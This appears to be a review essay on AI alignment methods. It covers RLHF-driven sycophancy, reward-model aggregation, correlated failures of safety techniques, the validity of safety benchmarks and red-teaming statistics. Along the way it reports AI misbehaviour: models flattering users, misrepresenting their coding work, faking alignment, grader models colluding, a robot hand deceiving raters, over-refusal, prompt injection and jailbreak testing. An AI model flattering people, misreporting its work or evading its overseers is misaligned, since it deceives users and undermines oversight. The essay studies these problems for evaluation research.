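OpenAI released the update after it scored well on standard evaluations and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Those users' approval was poor evidence that the training had worked, because they judged the model in much the same way as the users whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were used to train it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a launch, and it relied on the evaluation scores and the user trial instead. It has since promised to treat problems of behaviour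 and personality as reasons to hold back a release.

Casper, Davies and colleagues had anticipated this two years earlier in their survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They warned that cost would push companies to use free feedback from their products' users, and that this data could be biased.

Shapira and colleagues worked out when a bias of this kind grows. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 40 percent of the time and otherwise corrects the user. Raters slightly favour agreement, so the reward model scores agreeing answers 1 and corrections 0.5. With β at 1, training raises agreement to 52 percent. Lowering β to 0.25 gives the reward more influence, and agreement reaches 83 percent. A model surer of its facts, which agreed only 1 percent of the time at first, would reach 7 percent under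 the stronger training.

Training can increase agreement even when agreeing answers score lower on average. Suppose all corrections score 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, an unusually charming one, scores 3. The average agreeing answer then scores 0.3. Starting from an even split, gentle training with β at 2 reduces agreement to 45 percent, but hard training with β at 0.5 raises it to 85 percent, nearly all of it the charming kind. A developer who checked only the averages, or only a lightly trained model, would expect hard training to reduce agreement. Shapira and colleagues found such reward gaps to be common in their experiments. They propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop training from increasing sycophancy.

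Raters seem to be biased toward answers that match the user's views. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing comparisons in which such answers were more likely to win. But Casper and colleagues noted that models without RLHF are sycophantic too, and that it was unclear how much RLHF contributed.

Sycophancy was still common in 2026. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models on 390 scenarios designed to tempt them into it, and their failure rates ranged from 26 percent (Grok 4.6) to 64 percent (Gemini 3.8 Flash). A system prompt that told the models to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's rate from 27 to 3 percent and Gemini's from 64 to 7. But the same prompt made the models do worse in 110 other scenarios, where the user deserved some validation. Gemini's failure rate there rose from under 6 percent to 42, and Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 2 to 13.

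Newer models are less sycophantic on some measures but not on others. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave people more considerations for their view than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) audited three generations of Google's Gemini and found that sycophancy had become less common, though not steadily, but did more damage to truthfulness when it occurred. Invitations to flatter the user's ego drew much more sycophancy than unethical proposals did. Developers have worked for years on getting models to refuse unethical proposals, and users have little reason to complain about compliments.

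The effect of a prompt suggests that these models can already tell when a user is wrong. If so, their sycophancy is mostly a default that results from what companies choose to reward. A developer could undo it without much difficulty, though the model would become somewhat colder.

### Three raters and one score

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. This problem is inherent in a standard reward model, which gives each answer one score no matter how many people did the rating.

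Suppose three raters compare a blunt answer with a gentle one. Two always prefer the blunt answer and one always prefers the gentle one. The reward model learns that the blunt answer wins 67 percent of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.69. It would learn the same gap from three raters who had no firm view and each picked the blunt answer two times in three. The scores therefore can't distinguish raters who want different things from raters who hardly care.

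Training then exaggerates the majority's lead. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and β is 1, the trained model is blunt 67 percent of the time, which matches the raters' votes. If β is 0.2, it is blunt 97 percent of the time, and the third rater almost never gets a gentle answer.

With three answers, the score can fail to reflect any of the raters' preferences. If the first rater ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, then two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so the best-fitting reward model gives all three answers the same score, even though every rater has definite preferences.

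The result also depends on who does the rating. Casper and colleagues report that about half of InstructGPT's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, about half were between 25 and 34, and OpenAI had selected raters partly for agreeing with its researchers. Anthropic let its crowd workers define "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues see this as avoiding a decision that someone should make openly.

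Developers could train separate reward models for groups who disagree, or let users choose the manner they like. This would help with disagreements about how blunt a model should be, but it would help less when the answer one person gets affects others, as with instructions for a weapon. AI raters apply one set of principles consistently, but the disagreement then arises earlier, among the people who write those principles.

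### Are preferences the right target?

Some critics think better raters and better arithmetic would not solve the problem. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) combines three old philosophical problems into an argument against training an AI towards any fixed statement of human values. The first is Hume's observation that facts alone never settle what ought to happen. A rater's choice might express a moral conviction, a whim, conformity or a misreading of the question, but the recorded choice looks the same in each case, so more data of the same kind won't show which it was.

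Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If he was right, any single score has to settle conflicts between them arbitrarily. AI also changes the world in which people expressed their values. Someone who trains a model to get the user's consent has explicit approval in mind. Once people have grown attached to the assistant, they may approve things they would otherwise have refused, and the old examples don't establish whether that counts as consent.

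Spizzirri argues that each of the usual replies runs into one of the other problems. For example, a developer can keep several objectives instead of one score, but the model still has to choose one action, which requires weighing the objectives against each other.

This last step seems too strong, since judges and parents also act without a common measure of values, and we don't conclude that they can't act well. The argument also applies equally to written constitutions, so it gives no reason to prefer them to raters. Spizzirri aims it only at specifications that have stopped changing, and companies rewrite their principles and retrain their models every few months, which looks like a fair practical reply. Spizzirri answers that new preference data still uses the old concepts, but people do notice when a word like "consent" has started to cover two things, and they can write that down. The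 argument is more worrying for a system that acts on its own for a long time, or that changes the world faster than anyone revises its instructions. Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under outside monitoring, and leaves open whether a better approach to autonomous systems is achievable.

### The problems of 2023

Casper and colleagues wrote their survey when RLHF was the main way to prepare a language model for release. They sorted RLHF's problems into tractable ones, which better use of the method could solve, and fundamental ones, which would need some other method. Careless raters were a tractable problem. The fundamental problems included that people can't judge difficult work well and can be fooled. In one of the survey's examples, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. The raters saw only a flat picture, so the hand learned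 to move between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be grasping it.

Some of these problems are now smaller. RLHF had not protected models from prompt injection, in which instructions in a web page or email hijack the model. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.8 percent of such attacks, compared with 96.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In outside tests by the company Gray Swan, attackers with fifteen tries succeeded in 8.5 percent of cases, down from 27 percent. OpenAI attributes the progress to training against an automated attacker. Astra also made substantially fewer factual errors when tested on conversations where users had caught earlier models in a mistake. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was more accurate overall than its predecessor but invented factual claims slightly more often.

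AI raters have made feedback cheaper, and training on answers that a program can check avoids the limits of human judgment. The survey's two fundamental problems remain for work that a program can't check, such as an essay or advice on whether to leave a job. Models may also mislead people about work that could in principle be checked. In coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, Astra still misrepresented what it had done, but about a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

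Much of the progress came from methods that no longer fit the survey's definition of RLHF. Developers therefore seem to have dealt with the fundamental problems by adding other protections, roughly as Casper and colleagues recommended.

### Which techniques fail together?

Adding protections helps most if they don't all fail for the same reason. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate that if ten techniques each fail one time in ten, independently, all ten fail together one time in ten billion, but if they always fail in the same circumstances, all ten fail together one time in ten.

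They compared seven techniques, including RLHF and AI feedback. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor and ideally surpasses it. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and adjusts activations linked to traits such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, whose combined work then trains a stronger one.

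For each technique, Dung and Mai asked whether seven conditions would create a real chance of failure:

- Developers won't pay much for safety, in money or lost performance.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
- AI systems collude.
- Something sets off emergent misalignment.
- Judging work is not much easier than doing it.
- Models generalise from safety training in dangerous ways.

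The answers come from argument and published findings, with no new experiments. In the table, "yes" means the technique is vulnerable.

| | Cost | Capability | Faking | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
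| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | yes | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are likely to fail together. AI feedback has every weakness of RLHF and adds the risk of collusion, because the grading model might cooperate with the model it grades. Replacing human raters has therefore saved money without giving developers an independent safeguard. Dung and Mai want more research on combining debate with representation engineering, because the only weakness these methods share is dangerous generalisation, but they knew of nobody who had built debate into a leading model.

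The table is a rough guide. It gives a remote possibility the same weight as a likely one, and two techniques that share a weakness may not fail at the same time. Some entries may also be too pessimistic. Inoculation prompting, for instance, prevented emergent misalignment in the insecure-code experiment while still using ordinary fine-tuning. Dung and Mai also left out verifiable rewards and deliberative alignment. By their reasoning, checking answers with a program would remove the difficulty of judging them for some tasks, but a model could still generalise badly from either kind of training.

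### What the field is locked in to

The field does not look locked in to RLHF as a method. If it were, newcomers would have kept choosing the original version regardless of its faults. Instead, DPO dropped the reward model and the reinforcement learning, AI raters took over many of the comparisons from humans, and reasoning models learn from rewards that involve no preferences.

Preference data is more entrenched. It is still the obvious signal for tone and tact, and a chatbot can collect votes from its users at almost no cost, so a more popular chatbot gets more data. This is a weak case of increasing returns. When training on user votes caused problems in 2025, OpenAI restored the old model within days, and a developer can reduce the weight on one signal without changing the others.

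Nearly all of these changes happen after a base model has learned to predict text. Dung and Mai point out that RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering are easy to combine with this approach. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its values in the same process, and Scientist AI would need a new kind of training. David, writing about typewriters, called this need for compatibility technical interrelatedness. A technique that fits existing base models is easy to try and quick to adopt, while one that doesn't has to compete with the whole system. Dung and Mai doubt that private laboratories will fund a technique of the second kind, since they would risk falling behind.

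If there is lock-in, it is therefore to the wider idea of finishing a base model and then shaping it. Merit could also explain this pattern, because text prediction has been an extremely productive way to build capable models, which gives developers good reason to start with it. Alignment work has also begun to move earlier in training. OpenAI's improvements to Astra's alignment started with the composition of the data for the first stage of training.

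## Has benchmark culture narrowed what counts as safety?

OpenAI's evidence that GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection better than GPT-5.6 Sol is a pair of percentages from tests run on both models. Developers support many of their safety claims this way. Scores are quick to produce and easy to compare, but they support a safety claim only if the test has construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the concept for tests of traits that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence.

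### A contest for speech recognition

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) describes a benchmark as having four parts: a problem, a dataset split into training and test examples, a scoring rule, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a benchmark from the 1990s, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small grey image. Researchers train a program on some of the images and test it on the rest. The score is the share of test images it gets right, and the leaderboard ranks programs by score. The best now reach about 99.87 percent, so MNIST no longer distinguishes between good methods.

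Benchmarking took hold in AI through DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. For decades, DARPA gave leading AI researchers large grants with few conditions. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, recount that in the 1980s DARPA's managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, so they watched speakers at meetings for nervousness and sweating.

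In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed awarding a grant by contest. Each team's program would transcribe recordings it had not processed before. The team whose program got the most words right would win, and every team would have to share its methods. DARPA called this the common task framework. The first contest, in 1987, compared a program built on rules of language with a statistical one that learned from data. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering", but it won narrowly that year and decisively the next, against a larger field. Researchers in other areas copied the format, and leading machine-learning conferences eventually came to expect most papers to report a record score.

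Some form of benchmark would probably have appeared in AI without DARPA. Bill Highleyman had set out many of the same principles in a 1959 thesis on handwriting and mailed his data to other researchers, and structural biologists have run a contest in predicting protein shapes since 1994. Without DARPA's money, though, benchmarks might have remained one kind of evidence among several.

### One very productive crop

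Koch and Peterson think the field lost variety in achieving this success. Researchers who judge each other's work informally consider many qualities, such as whether a method is simple and whether anyone can explain its results. A leaderboard usually ranks methods on accuracy alone. Early machine-learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which gave authors a reason to look for methods that need little data. Tables of accuracy have largely replaced these graphs.

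In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the contest on ImageNet, a benchmark of 1.3 million labelled photographs, by a wide margin. It had nearly the same design as a network from 1989, but its makers trained it on graphics chips, which allowed it to have 60 million parameters instead of 10,000. Researchers then found that scores kept improving with larger networks and more data. For researchers whose careers depend on record scores, the safest plan is to make a slight improvement to the method that holds the record. Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop. They estimate that the number of publications on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while the number on other methods stayed flat.

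The other methods' output stayed flat while the field grew, so their share shrank, but this doesn't show that benchmarks caused the shift to neural networks. Koch and Peterson point out that the other methods could not make as much use of graphics chips and enormous datasets, and large technology companies had plenty of both. Researchers who cared only about what worked would also have switched.

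Benchmarks also helped deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, overcome prejudice. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls the stigma it carried. He thinks that without striking results on a test everyone understood, the field might have taken many more years to accept it, or might never have accepted it. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, also counts deep learning as a triumph for benchmarking. The 1987 speech contest fits this account, since an unfashionable method won there too.

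But the same practice had earlier counted against neural networks. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recall that rival methods scored better in the late 1990s, so most researchers turned away from networks. Neural machine translation existed by 1997, but older statistical systems dominated until enough data and computing power became available. A benchmark can show that an unpopular method has become better, but it gives nobody a reason to work on the method before then. Neural networks survived because a small group kept working on them through years of poor results. An approach to AI safety that needs ten years of work before it scores well would need researchers who are similarly persistent.

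### From speech to safety

Safety researchers were late to adopt benchmarks but then did so quickly. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which about 46 percent of the safety benchmarks dated from 2023. Benchmarks are attractive because developers can run them repeatedly while building a model, other people can check the results, and regulators have begun to rely on them. A shared list of harmful requests also lets researchers compare automated red-teaming methods.

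In ordinary machine learning, a statistical argument justifies treating a program's error rate on a test as a good estimate of its error rate in use, provided that the test examples are a random sample of the cases it will handle, there are enough of them, and nobody has used them to build the program. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that any more ambitious claim needs further assumptions, which somebody has to state and defend.

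Harmful requests fit this argument badly. People who want a model to misbehave change their wording until something works, so a fixed list is not a random sample of what they will try. Developers can also train a model to refuse the published examples. Lotfi and colleagues stress a deeper difference, which is that people have to decide together what counts as safe, while whether a program transcribed a word correctly doesn't depend on who checks. They also argue that nobody has yet shown that better scores go with real progress on safety, as better scores did with progress on speech and images.

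### What 210 safety benchmarks test

The largest recent survey is *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026). It reviews 210 benchmarks meant to help prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and sorts them by how much people already knew about the risk each one addresses.

| What the benchmark looks for | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar risk, with the triggers fixed in advance | 170 | A set list of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round safety training |
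| New forms of a risk that people expect | 33 | Software that keeps rewriting prompts until one works |
| A problem well known elsewhere in machine learning | 5 | Situations unlike anything in the training data |
| Something nobody had foreseen | 2 | Herd behaviour among several AI agents |

Eighty-one percent of the benchmarks cover only what their developers already knew to look for. Just 72 come with a list of what was left out, which readers need to judge how much a good score means.

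The scoring is about as uniform as the coverage. In 166 of the benchmarks, or 79 percent, the main or only result is a pass rate, so an insult counts as much as instructions for a nerve agent. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 have a scale with a stated, principled basis, such as an industry standard.

Engineers usually assess a risk by its severity and its likelihood, and a pass rate measures neither. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with an older model, Claude 3 Haiku. On one benchmark it failed to refuse 2.2 percent of requests about self-harm and 4.9 percent of hateful or toxic ones. In a large collection of real conversations, such requests made up about 5 and 14 in every 10,000. Multiplying each failure rate by the frequency of those requests gives about 11 self-harm failures and 69 failures over hateful or toxic content per million requests of all kinds.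 Accounting for frequency therefore widens the difference between the two categories from about twofold to sixfold. The calculation assumes that real users word their requests like those in the benchmark, and it leaves out severity, since one answer about self-harm may do more damage than many insults.

### One score for refusal

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests of whether HarmBench scores mislead people. HarmBench is a collection of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of which are part of HELM Safety, a leaderboard run at Stanford. HELM Safety has four sets of requests that a safe model should refuse. On three of them, the average model passes 92 to 94 percent of the items, so these sets do little to distinguish models. On the fourth, HarmBench, the average is 67 percent.

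Stewart and colleagues analysed the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench items to find out whether the total score measures a single trait, "harmful refusal", meaning a model's tendency to decline dangerous requests. Two language models had graded each answer on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a pass only when both gave full marks.

If it does, a model with more of this trait should be more likely to pass any item, although some items will be harder than others. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, expresses this with the same curve that turns reward-model scores into probabilities:

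P(model passes item) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's strength, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones.

The researchers fitted such curves to 80 percent of the results, used them to predict the rest, and repeated this with five random splits. The best version with one trait had an average loss of 0.322, which means it typically gave the actual result a probability of 72 percent. A version with three traits did better in every split, with an average loss of 0.258 and a typical probability of 77 percent. The three traits matched three kinds of item: 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

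Much of this gap seems to come from the copyright items. Whether a model can recite a song depends mainly on whether it memorised the words, which has little to do with recognising danger. With those items removed, two traits still predicted better than one in all five splits, but only slightly, with a loss of 0.278 compared with 0.293. This suggests the remaining items come fairly close to measuring a single trait.

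Stewart and colleagues also checked whether results depended on who had built the model. Two models equally strong in a single trait should be equally likely to pass a given item, whoever made them. When the researchers matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on overall strength, the companies' results still differed on 13 items. When they matched the models separately on each kind of item, only one difference remained. Most of the 13 differences may therefore have come from combining different kinds of items into one overall measure, though the audit can't rule out real differences between the companies, for example on cybercrime.

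Suppose one model refuses 268 of the 298 dangerous requests and 40 of the 100 copyright requests, while another refuses 209 and 99. Both score 308 out of 398, but the first helps with 30 dangerous requests and the second with 89.

A total score can be useful even when its parts measure different things. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns and which combines five signs that need not occur together. But doctors chose those signs for a medical purpose, whereas HarmBench weights each harm by its number of items, so copyright makes up 25 percent of the total and chemical and biological harm 14 percent. The audit also applies only to HELM's way of scoring the answers, and HarmBench's original scoring program might produce a different pattern.

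### Tests for agents

A scoring formula can mislead people even when every item is sound. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found an example in R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads 571 records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

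F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97 percent of the safe records, more than any other model, but scored only 0.70 because it missed many unsafe ones.

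F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless record, so a good score doesn't prove that a model can tell dangerous records from harmless ones. On balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, a model that gave every record the same label would score 0.5, no better than a coin toss. HarmBench has a similar weakness, since a model that refused every request would pass. Researchers have built separate tests for over-refusal that penalise models for refusing harmless requests.

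Wang and colleagues also ran 18 models on three benchmarks. Besides R-Judge, they used InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys instructions planted in the material it reads, and AgentHarm, which tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Higher figures are safer:

| Model | Harmless records recognised (R-Judge) | Planted instructions resisted (InjecAgent) | Harmful tasks avoided (AgentHarm) |
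|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, ranked first of the 18 on AgentHarm and last at recognising harmless records. AgentHarm counts a harmful task as avoided if the agent tries it and fails, so a weak model may look safe because it is incompetent. The three benchmarks test different behaviour, so there is no reason to expect their results to agree, but a developer who picked a model by one score could choose badly for an agent that faces the dangers the other two test.

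The measured correlation between two safety benchmarks also depends on how many models are tested. With seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm seemed to do badly on R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven would have shown a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Some benchmark scores do correlate with results on other tests. Models that avoided AgentHarm's tasks also tended to resist a separate set of jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.72 after controlling for general knowledge. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation supports a claim about compliance, not about safety in general.

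### Safety or capability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that models rank in much the same order on many safety benchmarks as they do on general capability. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

Desai and colleagues compared results from 53 models across 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Results on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to one another. The bias benchmark BBQ shows how this can happen. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly, and BBQ results correlate more closely with results on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies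 report for a new model.

Refusal is an exception. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so developers face a trade-off that tests of capability don't capture. Whether a benchmark looks like a test of knowledge can also depend on how the same answers are scored. In Wang and colleagues' data, F1 on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, while the share of harmless records recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. *Safetywashing* seems to be right about only some kinds of safety benchmark.

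Desai and colleagues also found that a shared scoring method predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject. A team that repeats a result on a second benchmark may therefore have confirmed little if both benchmarks use a language model as judge.

Most of these results also come from a single try at each question, which can miss rare failures. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99 times in 100 and each try is independent, someone who asks a hundred times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

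### Why researchers reuse flawed benchmarks

Benchmarks have increasing returns in Arthur's sense, because each new result makes a benchmark more useful to the next researcher. A researcher who tests a new model on HarmBench can compare it with the 81 models HELM has already tested, while a better new test would start with no results to compare against.

As Lotfi and colleagues note, established methods also come with years of tuning and shared software, so a researcher with a new approach must rebuild much of this before the scores are comparable. In another *Position* paper, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues that reviewers often mistake scale and complexity for depth. They may therefore prefer a large experiment with a higher score to a small one that explains why a method works.

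None of this ties researchers to one benchmark for long. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores had bunched together. Researchers usually respond by building a harder benchmark of the same form. Weak statistical practice also carries over. The paper cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16 percent of which used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If there is a lock-in, it is to ranking models by their pass rate on a fixed list of test items.

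### What could take their place

Some faults are easy to fix. HELM already publishes the result for every item, so it could report direct, contextual and copyright requests separately with almost no extra work. R-Judge could make balanced accuracy its headline score. Liebowitz and Margolis would call such faults remediable.

Replacing benchmarks altogether would be much harder. One candidate is the safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for every step. Engineers use safety cases in industries such as nuclear power. An AI developer might argue that a model lacks the knowledge to help build a weapon, or that monitoring would catch anyone who tried. Benchmark scores can still serve as evidence, but the developer must explain what each score is supposed to establish. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend something similar for benchmarks in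 general: stating the conclusion, listing the conditions it depends on, looking for evidence on both sides, and narrowing the conclusion to fit. The weakness of a safety case is that the company hoping to release the model may also write it.

Controlled trials measure how much a model's help improves what people can do. Researchers could randomly give half of a group of beginners an AI model and the other half only a search engine, then compare how many in each half complete a laboratory procedure. A refusal rate doesn't measure this, because a model may give help that makes no difference. But a trial can take months, so developers could not run one for every new version. For the most serious dangers, researchers would also have to use a harmless stand-in for the real task.

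Incident records cover faults that nobody thought to test for. GPT-4o's flattery became apparent within days of an update that had done well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. However, incidents reveal a fault only after it has affected someone, and a lack of incidents is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen.

All three kinds of evidence also lack what keeps benchmarks in use, a ready-made ranking that the next researcher can join. Whoever runs a trial of one model, or makes an argument about one product, therefore bears most of the cost. A government or a funder willing to wait for results would probably have to pay for the early work, as DARPA paid for the first speech recognition contests.

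## Why does red-teaming look the way it does, and what does it miss?

Red-teaming is meant to find faults that a benchmark's fixed questions miss, because testers can adapt as they learn how the system responds.

Red-teaming is much older than AI. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to the Prussian army's war games of the early nineteenth century, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. In American simulations during the Cold War, the red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency had such teams attack classified computer systems to find weak points, and companies later began to hire them too. A modern security team may probe a company's network, try to get into its offices and send its staff deceptive emails. It also checks whether anybody notices, so the test covers people and routines as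 well as software.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on how criminals and governments might abuse AI, recommended red-teaming in the broad sense of a team that attacks "the systems and practices of the organization". Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, co-authored it. Four years later, both were at Anthropic and co-authored an influential study with a much narrower format, in which one tester tries to get a bad answer from one model in conversation.

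### Five formats

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to try to get harmful replies from the company's models in conversation. At each turn, the worker compared two replies for harm, and at the end rated how successful the attempt had been. The workers produced almost 39,000 conversations. Models trained with RLHF became harder to red-team as they got larger, while plain language models did not.

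Earlier that year, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had replaced the human testers with a language model. It wrote half a million questions for a chatbot built on Gopher, and a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, flagged about 18,000 of the replies as offensive.

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to more than fifty experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, who wrote up whatever worried them. One group, at the Alignment Research Center, tested the model's actions rather than its answers, and found that it could not get hold of money and copy itself to other computers. That group later became METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI.

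The public took part in red-teaming in August 2023, when more than 2,200 visitors to DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, each spent 50 minutes at a laptop trying to make eight companies' models fail at set challenges.

Much red-teaming is now automated. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an attacking model writes the prompts, the target model answers and a judge model decides whether the answer is bad. Researchers then report an attack success rate.

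| Format | Who tests | Access | What counts as failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Crowdworkers | Chat | The worker finds the reply harmful | Average ratings for each kind of model |
| DeepMind, 2022 | A language model | Automatic questions in bulk | A classifier flags the reply | Share of replies flagged |
| GPT-4, before release | Invited experts | Early versions of the model | An expert finds something dangerous | Written findings |
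| DEF CON, 2023 | Conference visitors | 50 minutes of chat | A grader accepts the attempt | Points and a public report |
| Automated runs | An attacking model | As many tries as the budget allows | A judge model decides | Success rate |

These formats share little except that testers mostly look at the model's replies. The public therefore learns very little from an announcement that a company has red-teamed its model. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) lists questions organisers should answer, including what they are testing, which adversary they have in mind, what weakness they are looking for and how many testers are outsiders.

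### How to get any success rate you like

Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests. The model always refuses 80 of them, but it gives a harmful answer to each of the other 20 one time in ten. If each try at a request has probability p of producing a harmful answer, and the tries are independent, then after K tries:

P(at least one harmful answer) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With one try per request, the expected success rate is 2 percent. With ten tries, each of the 20 weak requests has a 65 percent chance of producing at least one harmful answer, so the expected rate rises to 13 percent. With fifty tries, the rate for the same model reaches 20 percent.

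Now suppose the judge makes mistakes. It catches every harmful answer but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless ones. That sounds like a good judge, but each extra try gives it another chance to raise a false alarm:

| Tries per request | Perfect judge | Judge with 2 percent false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% |
| 10 | 13% | 29% |
| 50 | 20% | 71% |

A real judge would probably repeat the same mistake on similar answers, so the last figure is too high for most tests. But a reader who saw "71 percent" without the number of tries or the judge's error rate could not tell that the model refuses 98 times out of 100.

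Researchers have compared success rates calculated in different ways. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89 percent and another 31 percent. The higher score came from generating 392 answers to each request and submitting the most promising one, while the lower score came from submitting a single answer. If a request has a 1 percent chance of success on each try, it has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

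A judge can also make two equally safe models look different. In another of their examples, two models each give 50 bad answers out of 100. The judge catches 45 of the first model's bad answers and wrongly flags 15 of its good ones, for a measured rate of 60 percent. It catches 38 of the second model's bad answers and wrongly flags 8 good ones, for a rate of 46 percent. The judge is 80 percent accurate on both models, so its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to report the judge's errors separately for each model, which studies rarely do.

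The requests used in red-teaming may not be harmful. One study reported success rates above 80 percent on two OpenAI models. When ten "political" requests from that study were reread, one was judged to be a request that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were judged borderline, and two plainly fine.

Red-teaming is still useful as a search for failures, because one bad answer proves that a model can give it, however rarely it does so. A test that finds no failures is much harder to interpret, because small samples leave wide uncertainty. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) concentrates on rare failures, where this matters most. A model that fails once in a hundred tries has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 tries without a failure. To be equally sure that the failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million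 tries without a failure.

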